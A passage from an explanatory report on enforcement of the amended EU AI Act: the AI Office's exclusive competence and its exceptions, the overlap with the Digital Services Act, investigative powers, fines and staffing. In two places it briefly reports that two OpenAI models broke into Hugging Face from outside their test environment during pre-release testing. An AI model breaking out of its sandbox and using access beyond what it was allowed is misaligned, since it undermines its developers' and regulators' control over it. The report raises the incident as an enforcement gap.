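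The Commission had still not adopted the act in April 2026, according to Marcelin. The amendments have since added to what the act must cover, including how authorities govern the sandboxes and coordinate with one another. The proposal would have required national authorities to support joint sandboxes, but the final law only allows them to.

The Commission also wants more consistency among all regulatory sandboxes, not just those for AI. In September 2026 it proposed a non-binding recommendation, which *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states had agreed on the text by 4 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The recommendation encourages member states to set clear conditions for participants, make cross-border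 sandboxes easier and have procedures for stopping experiments that could cause harm.

Road tests under Article 60a are likely to vary more between countries than sandboxes, because the Commission does not have to write common rules for the national frameworks. A government that wants to attract carmakers could allow more cars, busier streets or less experienced drivers than its neighbours, provided it keeps the compulsory safeguards.

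## Which authority now enforces the Act against which AI systems?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been the only authority that can enforce the AI Act against a model developer's own AI systems, such as its chatbot, and against AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities supervise nearly everything else, including most organisations that only use these systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers EU institutions, as the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains.

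| | 2024 text | Proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and model from the same provider | AI Office, but not expressly alone | AI Office alone | AI Office alone |
| System and model from two companies in one group | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI Office alone |
| Other systems in very large platforms and search engines | National authorities | AI Office alone | AI Office alone |
| Exceptions for a developer's own systems | None | Regulated products | Regulated products and three more |
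| How fundamental rights bodies get AI Act documents | On request, after which they inform the market surveillance authority | Through the market surveillance authority | Through the market surveillance authority |

### What "exclusive" adds

The 2024 version of Article 75(1), which never took effect, would already have given the AI Office powers over a model developer's own systems, but it did not stop national authorities from investigating them too. According to a recital, however, supervision was to take place at EU level to avoid overlapping competences. For a developer's own chatbot, the amendments therefore mainly write into the article what lawmakers had already intended.

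The new Article 75(1) makes the AI Office "exclusively competent". A national authority that receives complaints about a developer's chatbot can pass them on, but it can no longer open its own case against the developer under the AI Act.

The final law also closes a loophole in the Commission's draft. According to Niestadt, the draft covered a system and model only if the same entity provided both. A group could have avoided the AI Office's oversight by having one subsidiary train the model and another sell the chatbot. The final law includes providers that belong to the same "undertaking". The Act does not define this word, but in EU competition law it means a single economic unit, typically a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls.

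It is still unclear which authority supervises some products. If a cloud company owns 30% of a model developer and builds an assistant on the developer's model, the two companies are probably still separate undertakings, so national authorities would supervise the assistant. Article 75 does not specify whether the AI Office would supervise the whole of a coding tool that sends easy questions to its provider's own model and difficult ones to a competitor's.

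The AI Office has authority over any AI system that "constitutes" a designated very large platform or search engine, or is integrated into one. This applies regardless of who developed the model, and even if the system uses no general-purpose model. An example is the software that chooses the next video on a designated video platform.

In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the EU justify the change on the grounds that the Commission already supervises general-purpose models and the largest platforms. This is a good argument in the case of the developer's chatbot. If it gives dangerous medical advice, the cause may be the model's training, the instructions the developer added, or a weak filter. An authority responsible for both the model and the chatbot can investigate all three without first settling which authority should handle the case.

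### The four exceptions

The final law leaves some of a developer's own systems to national authorities. These are:

- systems related to products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys, cars and machinery
- systems in point 2 of Annex III, which are safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
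- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
- systems for the administration of justice in point 8 of Annex III, such as software that helps judges research the law and apply it to the facts

The draft contained only the exception for products.

The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions has a drafting problem. Article 74(6) puts the high-risk systems of banks and insurers under their financial supervisors if the systems are directly connected with financial services. It does not mention police or border guards, so read literally, no police system could meet the condition. It makes more sense to apply the condition only to financial institutions.

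Even on that reading, the exception has little effect for the police. It covers only systems that a police force itself provides, and those would come under the AI Office only if the force had also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which few forces will ever do. If a model developer sells detectives a tool that assesses the reliability of evidence, the developer is the provider, and the AI Office supervises the tool.

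None of the four exceptions applies to systems in very large platforms and search engines.

### Why governments resisted centralisation

Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* described 226 pages of national comments from February 2026 as reflecting governments' growing desire to regain control of the most sensitive points. Its examples were sensitive data, the timetable, registration and AI literacy, but not the AI Office's powers. The exceptions governments obtained are therefore the main evidence of why they resisted those powers.

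The recitals give one reason, which is that responsibility should stay with national authorities where there is "specific sectoral supervision". This fits products and banks well. A financial supervisor already examines how a bank decides on loans, so it would be awkward for a second authority in Brussels to examine only the part that involves AI.

Sectoral supervision is a weaker explanation for the exceptions covering courts, police and borders. Governments presumably regard these as core functions of the state and did not want the Commission to inspect the software their judges use. Power grids and water supplies raise similar concerns about national security.

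The exceptions address these concerns for medical devices and power grids, but barely for policing. A bank that trains its own model remains under its financial supervisor, though the scope of that exception could be clearer. In comments collected by the Council of the European Union, Ireland asked for a separate definition of "financial institution" and suggested a list of the relevant laws, but the final law contains neither.

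Governments probably gained more from a limit on the AI Office's power over deployers. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. A ministry, hospital or police force that buys a developer's AI system therefore stays under national supervision, even if none of the four exceptions applies.

### Seven cases

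Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model and sells several products based on it. The table shows who would supervise these products and some related ones.

| Case | Who supervises it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office | The same provider made the model and the system |
| An unrelated firm's hiring tool, built on a licence to use the model | National authority | The firm is a separate undertaking |
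| A sister company's hiring tool, built on the same model | AI Office | Both companies belong to one undertaking |
| The developer's medical device, which looks for tumours in scans | National authority | Exception for regulated products |
| The developer's safety system for running a power grid | National authority | Exception for critical infrastructure |
| An AI feature in a designated video platform | AI Office | The feature is part of a very large online platform |
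| An employer that uses the developer's chatbot | National authority | The employer is an unrelated deployer |

The two hiring tools may work identically and reject the same applicants, but they have different supervisors only because of who owns the companies. If the developer buys the unrelated firm, supervision of that firm's tool moves from the national authority to the AI Office. It would also move if the firm retrained the model so heavily that the firm became the provider of a new general-purpose model.

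Even if the unrelated firm stays independent, the national authority may need the AI Office's help. The hiring tool might rank women lower because of something in the model, which only the AI Office supervises. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office under Article 75(3), which the amendments did not change. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant.

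National authorities still enforce the Act against the medical device but not against the developer's chatbot, even though the chatbot may give similar advice. Disputes could arise if a chatbot acquires a feature that counts as a medical device. The exception applies to systems "related to" regulated products, a vague phrase that might also cover a voice assistant in a car.

For AI systems used in the power grid, the enforcing authority depends on the system's purpose. Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components, such as software that disconnects part of the grid to prevent a blackout. If the developer also sells the grid operator a tool that writes customers' bills, the exception does not cover that tool, and the AI Office enforces the Act against it.

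The AI Office supervises the feature in the video platform even if a small outside supplier made it. But if the supplier remains the provider and the platform is only a deployer, the limit on deployers means that the AI Office supervises the supplier while a national authority enforces the platform's duties as a deployer. The Commission already supervises that platform under the Digital Services Act, so this splits supervision that the amendments were meant to bring together. The split does not arise if the platform is the provider, for example because it had the feature developed and offers it under its own name.

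When an employer uses the chatbot, the AI Office enforces the provider's duty to ensure that the chatbot tells people they are dealing with AI, while the national authority enforces the employer's duty to disclose any deepfake it publishes. An employer that adapts the chatbot to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, but the national authority remains responsible because the model belongs to another company. If the developer's own personnel department uses the chatbot, it comes under the AI Office because the deployer and the provider are the same company.

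### Has any chatbot been designated under the Digital Services Act?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online services such as social networks and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to designated services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Together with Reddit and Roblox, it brought the number of designated platforms and search engines to 28 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*).

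OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has until January 2027 to comply with the additional DSA duties. Stanciuc gives the deadline as the end of November, but the Commission's notice allows four months. The AI Office's competence does not depend on that date, because Article 75 refers only to the designation.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report 159.1 million search users in the EU, but note that people often use ChatGPT without searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision as covering information retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the decision does not separate the two, and leave open whether the Commission will ever designate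 the chat function separately. Before the decision, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, had argued that ChatGPT should count as both a search engine and a platform.

The AI Office would supervise ChatGPT under the AI Act even without the designation, because OpenAI made both the chatbot and its models.

The dispute could still affect other companies. Suppose a recruitment firm lets people use its CV-sorting tool from within ChatGPT. If the designation covers the whole service, the tool might be "integrated into" a very large search engine, and the AI Office would supervise the recruitment firm. If it covers only the search function, the firm would probably stay with its national authority. The designation could also matter for a medical feature in ChatGPT, because the exception for products applies to a developer's own systems but not to systems in very large search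 engines.

### How the two laws fit together

The same AI feature can now come under both the AI Act and the DSA, and a different part of the Commission enforces each. The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks of their services, reduce them and undergo independent audits. According to the recitals to the amendments, this process is the "first point of entry" for assessing their AI systems.

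For ChatGPT, the Commission's DSA staff would therefore begin with OpenAI's risk assessment. They may ask the AI Office whether it has already assessed the same system and whether one of the AI Act's bans applies. OpenAI's assessment may also have to cover more than search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could qualify as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to assess under the DSA in any case.

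Good DSA paperwork does not protect a company from the AI Act. The AI Office can still investigate and penalise it afterwards.

Officials may use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If a confidential document from a DSA inquiry showed that a platform's image tool undresses people in photographs, the AI Office would need the company's consent to use the document, and few companies would consent. The AI Office could instead request the information again under the AI Act, but it is unclear from the recitals whether a tip from DSA colleagues would count as using the information.

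This protects companies from a regulator that collects documents for one purpose and keeps them for another. But it also weakens the argument that enforcement will be more coherent if the Commission is responsible for both laws.

The authorities must also coordinate their fines. Grok was already under DSA investigation when the Commission designated ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The maximum fine is 6% of global revenue under the DSA and 7% under the AI Act for a banned practice. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face fines of up to €600 million and €700 million respectively. The recitals require authorities to respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence, and to take earlier fines for the same conduct into account so that the total stays proportionate. But they mention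 only final decisions, so a first fine still under appeal might not count.

### What national authorities can still do

A national authority that suspects an infringement involving a system under the AI Office's control can send the AI Office a reasoned request. Under Article 75(2a), the authority must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions it thinks the company has infringed and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion.

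For example, the Portuguese authority might find that a developer's voice assistant does not tell callers they are speaking to a machine. It could record 30 calls, count how many lacked this disclosure, and send the results with a request for action to the AI Office in Brussels. The request would go through Portugal's single point of contact, which deals with the Commission and other countries on the AI Act. If the request arrives on 1 February, the AI Office has until 1 June to announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not. If the AI Office goes ahead, it must keep the Portuguese contact point informed of major developments and the outcome.

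The four-month limit applies only to the AI Office's reply. The Office must also reply "without undue delay", so an urgent case should take less time. In the meantime, the Portuguese authority cannot take its own measures against the provider under the AI Act, and Article 75 gives it no way to appeal if the AI Office declines. This is tolerable for a misleading voice assistant, but it would be much worse for a system that produces sexual images of schoolchildren, although the police and data protection authorities could still act under other laws.

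The Commission has opened an online tool that lets individuals complain about matters under the AI Office's exclusive competence without going through a national authority, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai.

Complaints and requests matter because the AI Office may be slow to notice a problem on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. According to 高, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. That incident concerned models, for which the Commission was already responsible. But an authority in Lisbon will usually hear about a fault in the Portuguese version of a chatbot before anyone in Brussels does.

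National authorities also have to help the AI Office, including with inspections on their territory. If an investigation requires access to a public authority's data or AI system, the market surveillance authority must assist. This gives governments some reassurance that AI Office staff will not examine a ministry's computers by themselves. (What the AI Office can do during an investigation, how it receives incident reports and whether it has enough staff are separate matters.)

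The AI Office must notify a country's authority before it bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls a system on that country's market. The authority then has time to warn of practical consequences, for example that 40 hospitals use the system to schedule operations, but it has no veto. The AI Office must also consult national authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the Office a good deal of discretion.

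### How many countries have an authority?

Each member state had to designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that carry out outside assessments, by 2 August 2025. Most missed the deadline. The latest full count comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. On 17 June 2026, it found that:

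- 9 member states had designated both types of authority
- 12 had designated one, or had announced plans or proposed a law
- 6 had designated neither

The Commission's own list was even shorter in March, with single points of contact for only 8 of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that the situation improved between March and June. Both are several months old, and more countries have probably designated authorities since.

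Some member states were not ready to enforce the Act when the new rules began to apply. On 6 August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still lacked a national supervisor, so Danes had no national channel for complaints. Belgium, Austria and Croatia, the countries named in the 81 MEPs' letter, were still not ready in late November.

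Formally designating authorities may not be enough either. In September 2025, when the Irish government was calling itself one of the few that were fully ready, Euronews reported that Ireland had spread the work over some 15 authorities. Using existing regulators makes sense if each already knows its sector, but someone has to decide which of them takes a case that concerns several. Germany's single point of contact is the Bundesnetzagentur, which describes itself in *Single Point of Contact* as the only such contact for the Commission and for its counterparts in other countries.

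A country without a single point of contact lacks the channel through which its authorities are supposed to send requests to the AI Office. The AI Office also cannot step in for a missing national authority, so it does not become responsible for the unrelated firm's hiring tool if nobody in a country supervises it. An authority in another country can act if the firm also sells the tool there, but a tool that exists only in Croatian may escape supervision completely.

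The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against countries that fail to designate an authority. Germany had suggested extending the deadline for setting up national supervision, or at least delaying such proceedings, and Ireland wanted the other governments to consider this. The final law did not extend the deadline, which seems right, since countries already had two years between the Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement.

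### Documents for fundamental rights bodies

Article 77 deals with authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. They may need documents that companies produce to comply with the AI Act, even though they do not enforce it. For example, if an equality body receives complaints that a hiring tool rejects older applicants, the provider's technical documentation might show which age groups the provider tested the tool on and how well it worked for each.

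Under the 2024 text, the equality body could request such documentation itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it has to ask that authority, which must supply the documents or, where necessary, get them from the provider or deployer "without undue delay". The official reason for the change is to strengthen cooperation, and the two authorities must now help each other.

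The new version also has advantages for the equality body. It covers information as well as documents, and the authority must supply them electronically in a machine-readable format. The new wording also drops the old right's restriction to the use of high-risk systems listed in Annex III. A company may also find a market surveillance authority, which can penalise it, harder to ignore than a small equality body.

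Going through an intermediary can slow an investigation down. "Without undue delay" is not a fixed deadline, and an understaffed market surveillance authority will have its own cases. The equality body must also show that it needs the documents for its work, and the two authorities could disagree about that. Such a disagreement would be particularly uncomfortable if the hiring tool belonged to a ministry in the same government. In a country without a market surveillance authority, the equality body has nowhere to send its request.

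It is also not entirely clear where an equality body should send a request about a developer's own chatbot. Presumably it should go to the AI Office, which acts as a market surveillance authority for such systems, but Article 77 does not mention the Office.

Article 77, however, leaves the "competences, tasks, powers and independence" of these bodies intact. According to the recitals, they also keep any power under other laws to request information directly from companies. A data protection authority can therefore still use the GDPR to demand documents from the provider of the hiring tool without asking anyone's permission.

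This helps some equality bodies more than others, depending on their powers under national law. A body that can already compel companies to answer loses little and gains a second way to get the documents. But if a body can only investigate complaints and publish recommendations, it now depends on the market surveillance authority for documents it could have requested itself under the 2024 text.

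## What can the AI Office do to a company it investigates?

The AI Office can demand documents, test a company's AI system, search its offices in the EU and fine it up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. Four new articles, 75a to 75d, set out the details of these powers over AI systems. The Commission's draft had left those details to a later act that the Commission would write itself. The Office's separate powers over general-purpose models come from the 2024 text.

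| | 2024 text | Proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers over AI systems | Those of a market surveillance authority | The same, with details in a later Commission act | The same, with details in Articles 75a to 75d |
| Fines by the AI Office on companies behind AI systems | No specific rules | Left to the later act | For a breach of any provision that applies |
| Daily penalty payments | None | Not mentioned | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
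| Serious incidents | Report to the country where they happened | Not mentioned | Report to the AI Office |
| Outside conformity assessment | Notified body | Commission, which may delegate to a notified body | AI Office, with the work delegated to a notified body |

### Why lawmakers wrote the powers into the law

The European Commission's draft would have required the Commission to adopt an implementing act defining the AI Office's powers and procedures, including its ability to impose fines. It set no deadline. Since the Parliament cannot veto an implementing act, the Commission would have had considerable control over how it could search and punish companies.

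The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain in the recitals to the final law that the general powers of a market surveillance authority were not enough for the AI Office. Lawmakers had to "specify, complement, and frame" the essential parts of those powers, along with the safeguards for companies. General market surveillance law was written for national authorities, which can use their own country's rules on penalties, but the AI Office has no national law to rely on.

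The draft could also have left an enforcement gap, though the recitals do not mention it. It would have stopped national authorities from acting against a developer's own chatbot while the AI Office was still waiting for the act that would let it impose fines.

According to the recitals, where the new articles restrict a power, the AI Office may not get around the restriction by using a similar general power. For example, it cannot avoid the conditions for an inspection by relying on the general right of market surveillance authorities to enter business premises.

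### From a complaint to an inspection

The voice assistant in the earlier example does not tell callers in Portugal that they are speaking to a machine. Suppose its developer has a turnover of €10 billion and its European base in Dublin.

The AI Office can look into this on its own initiative, at the request of the Portuguese authority, or in response to a caller's complaint. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, as 高 reports. It can ask questions before it formally opens an investigation. To open one, it needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and must notify the developer.

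The Office can ask a developer for information through a simple request or a binding decision. The developer may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. It can challenge a binding decision before the Court of Justice of the EU, but ignoring one can lead to a fine and daily penalty payments.

The amendments are inconsistent about fines for incomplete answers. When the AI Office sends a company a simple request, Article 75a requires the Office to warn only of fines for incorrect or misleading information. Article 75c also allows fines for incomplete information and does not distinguish between the two kinds of request. A developer that answers four of five voluntary questions should probably say that it has left one out.

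Next, the Office can order the developer to give it access to the voice assistant and explain how it works. The Office could make test calls in Portuguese and ask to see the instructions the developer gave the underlying model. It can also order the developer to keep its call logs and other evidence, and appoint outside experts. Article 74(13) allows access to source code only for high-risk systems, and only if documents and tests have proved insufficient. The voice assistant is not high-risk, so the Office would normally have no access to its code.

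If the Office suspects that the developer is hiding something, it can inspect the developer's premises in Dublin, but it must inform the Irish market surveillance authority beforehand. Its officials may enter the building, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files for as long as the inspection requires. If the developer obstructs them, the Irish authority must help, with the police if necessary.

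The AI Office can enter only property in the EU. Many of the largest developers have their headquarters in the United States, so an on-site inspection may well not reach their engineers and most useful records. The Office can also inspect remotely, and for these companies a binding order to provide access will probably matter more than a visit.

Irish law may require a court's permission for the search. The judge must check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask how serious the suspected breach is and why the Office suspects it. But the judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can review whether the Office's decision is legal. Even if the developer later wins there, officials will already have seen its files. National and EU courts have long divided their roles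 in a similar way in the Commission's competition cases.

### Commitments, findings and the decision

The developer can try to end the case by offering commitments. For example, it might offer to add a spoken notice in every language within four weeks and to send the Office the results of monthly test calls. If the Office accepts the commitments, it makes them binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the developer breaks its commitments, or the developer supplied wrong or incomplete information.

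Commitments would suit this case quite well, because the fault is easy to fix and callers would benefit sooner. They are less suitable if the company disputes what the law requires, because the Office would close the case without ruling on the dispute and other companies would learn little about what the law allows.

If there is no deal, the Office must send the developer its preliminary findings, including the measures it is considering. The developer then has a right to respond. General market surveillance law, which applies here under Article 75d, gives it at least ten working days unless the matter is too urgent.

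If the Office still finds a breach, it adopts a decision in which it can order the developer to add the notice within a reasonable period. It can impose a fine at the same time. It can also restrict the voice assistant or take it off the market, and charge the developer for the full cost of the investigation, including staff costs. If it finds no grounds for such a decision, it must formally close the case. The four articles set no deadline for finishing an investigation.

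The developer can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Fines go into the EU's general budget rather than to the AI Office.

### What protects the company?

The developer has a right to see the Office's file, under terms that the two sides negotiate to protect business secrets. If they cannot agree, the Office sets the terms. The right does not cover internal documents or correspondence between the Office and national authorities, so the developer might never see the letter in which the Portuguese authority asked for action. However, the Office can disclose the recorded calls if it needs them to prove the breach.

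The Office must publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and penalties, including the company's name and the main content of the decision. It does not have to publish a decision to open an investigation. This spares a company the publicity if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, but outsiders may not know which cases are under way.

The Office has five years to impose a fine. If the breach is continuing, the five years start only when the breach ends. Suppose the voice assistant went on sale in September 2026 and the developer added the notice on 1 March 2027. The Office could fine the developer until about the start of March 2032. Once a decision is final, the Office has another five years to enforce it.

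The rules on limitation periods contain a small drafting error. Article 75c requires the Commission to specify these periods, including what interrupts them, in the implementing act mentioned in Article 75d(3). But Article 75d(3) allows but does not require such an act, and it mentions access to the file rather than limitation periods. The recitals suggest that lawmakers wanted one act to cover both. Until the Commission adopts it, it is unclear whether, for instance, a request for information restarts the five-year period.

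### How high can the penalties go?

For the developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximums are:

| Conduct | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Banned practice | €700 million |
| Breach of any other provision | €300 million |
| Ignoring a binding order or breaking a binding commitment | €300 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €100 million |
| Daily penalty payment | About €1.37 million per day |

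The fines follow the levels in Article 99, including the lower maximums for SMEs and small mid-caps. The main difference is that the AI Office can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching any provision that applies to it, even one that Article 99(4) does not list.

This rule can lead to very different penalties for the same breach. Once the high-risk rules apply, a developer that fails to register a system it considers exempt could face a fine of up to €300 million from the AI Office. An unrelated company that does the same with a system built on somebody else's model would face the penalty set by national law, which might be a warning. The recitals do not justify the difference. The difference probably exists because the AI Office cannot apply national penalties, so without this rule it could not fine a company for such a breach at all.

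The same rule presumably leaves the 7% maximum fine for banned practices in place. Read literally, it sets a 3% maximum for "any applicable provision", which would include the bans. But Article 75c also applies Article 99(3), which sets the 7% maximum only for banned practices. Applying that article would be pointless for the AI Office if the 3% maximum replaced it.

#### What does "5%" mean?

Daily penalty payments are meant to make a company comply, for example by answering a binding request, submitting to an inspection or keeping a commitment. The Act caps each day's payment at 5% of the "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" of the previous financial year.

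The table is based on reading this as 5% of average daily turnover. An annual turnover of €10 billion is about €27.4 million per day, and 5% of that is €1.37 million. If the developer adds the notice six weeks late, it could owe about €57.5 million in addition to any fine. A start-up with an annual turnover of €5 million would owe at most about €685 per day.

But the sentence can also mean 5% of annual turnover for each day. The developer would then owe up to €500 million per day, and after 20 days the payments could equal its entire annual turnover. Lawmakers can hardly have wanted this, since the same article requires the payments to be proportionate. The Digital Services Act contains nearly the same phrase, and the Commission describes that act's limit as 5% of average daily turnover.

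The word "income" is more likely to cause disputes. The Act does not define it or specify when the Office should use income rather than turnover. If it meant profit, the Office could not use it to calculate a payment for a developer that loses money. Several large AI developers lose money, so the Office will presumably use turnover for them.

### Incident reports and outside assessments

If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, its provider normally reports the incident to the authority of the country where it happened. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers supervised by the AI Office report to the Office instead. The deadlines in Article 73 stay the same: generally 15 days at most, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

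The Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Suppose the Dublin developer also sells a hiring tool, and the Office learns that the tool rejected every applicant over 50 at a Spanish company. The Office must tell the Irish authority, but the article does not expressly require it to tell the Spanish market surveillance authority. This omission is strange because the Spanish authority supervises the employer using the tool.

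Providers presumably have nothing to report under this rule before the high-risk requirements start on 2 December 2027. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for third-party conformity assessments of the systems it supervises. The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body that the provider pays directly. The draft would have allowed the Commission to do the assessment itself, but the final law requires it to delegate. The Commission can withdraw the job immediately from a body that performs badly.

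This will affect few systems. Of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise emotions, can require an outside assessment. National authorities will still supervise most regulated products.

For those few, the change has a clear advantage because the Commission, rather than the provider, seems to choose the notified body. Providers can normally make that choice themselves, which gives them an incentive to look for a lenient body. The arrangement is more awkward if something goes wrong later, because the AI Office might have to investigate a system that a notified body approved on the Commission's behalf.

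### The separate powers over models

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office's main powers are to request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. These powers come from Articles 91 to 93 and 101.

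| | AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Articles 75a to 75d | Articles 91 to 93 and 101 |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | At least 21 days |
| Highest maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Lower maximum for smaller companies | Yes | No |
| Detailed procedural rules | Still to come | Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 |

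*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* applies only to models, although its title refers to "certain proceedings" under the AI Act. The Commission based it on the articles about evaluating models and fining their providers. It adopted the regulation on 20 July 2026, a week before the amendments took effect, when Articles 75a to 75d did not yet apply. A company under investigation for its chatbot therefore cannot rely on the 21 days.

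Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure it runs on, and can demand at least as much access to the model as the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch how officials test the model. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings.

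The company's right to see the file is also defined more precisely. Outside lawyers and experts can normally read the documents without redactions, but may not pass them on to the company. The company may answer the preliminary findings in at most 50 pages, not counting annexes. The limitation period is five years. Certain steps, including a request for information, restart it, but it can last no more than ten years in total unless a court case suspends it.

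One incident can involve both sets of rules. If a developer's chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon, the Office might investigate the chatbot under Article 75a and the model under Article 92. It may share what it learns between the two cases, because Article 75a(8) requires only that the information be used for the purposes of the AI Act.

#### Can the Office act before a model is released?

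The powers are less clear for models that are still in testing. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the New York Times described July's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. If the Act does exempt such incidents, this is a serious weakness, since a model can evidently do damage outside its developer's systems before release.

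Access may also not be enough. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. An official with full access to a model can repeat the developer's tests and get the same results without learning why the developer stopped there. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. Hungary has suggested going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

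### Does the Office have enough staff?

The Commission estimated in its proposal that the new work on AI systems, including the EU sandbox, would need 53 full-time posts. It planned to fill 15 by moving existing staff and to add the other 38. The cost would be about €7.7 million in 2027. These estimates were for the draft, and the final law changed which systems the Office supervises.

The best-known staff figure concerns models instead. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people. The New York Times later put the AI safety unit at about 40. These figures cover one unit rather than the entire AI Office, so they do not show a shortfall against the 53 posts.

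The final law requires that the Office get "adequate resources", but Article 64(3) leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. According to the recitals, the Office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The Commission's plan does not fit this very well, because only 5 of the 53 posts were for officials and the other 48 were for contract staff and experts on loan from national governments. Temporary staff may leave before a three-year case ends, and AI companies can offer them far more money.

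The Commission was recruiting more people for the Office when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts want a much larger expansion and asked for 160 staff by 2030 in an open letter, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) by the Czech site AI Founders. AI Founders expects the Office to act mostly on complaints until it grows. That seems likely, and it would favour users who know how to complain over those who never notice that a system has treated them badly.

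### Is enforcement too slow?

Axel Voss, a German MEP and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. He argued that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-changing technology. Uuk also summarises the New York Times' finding that a lack of staff and money had hampered enforcement.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said separately that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, and called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Her remarks do not really answer the complaint about speed or staff.

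For AI systems, the criticism came rather early. The Office had held its powers for only two months, and the high-risk rules do not apply yet, so it could enforce little more than the older bans, the transparency duties and the duty on AI literacy. The criticism is stronger for models, because their providers have had duties since August 2025 and the Office had a year to prepare before it could enforce them.

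The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the Office very cooperative before August but says it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help test models.

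*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Meanwhile, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

As of 5 December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have announced any formal investigation, binding commitment or fine under the AI Act, for either AI systems or models. It may have opened investigations into AI systems without announcing them, but it would have had to publish any fine.

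## What evidence is there that the changes cut costs without weakening protection?

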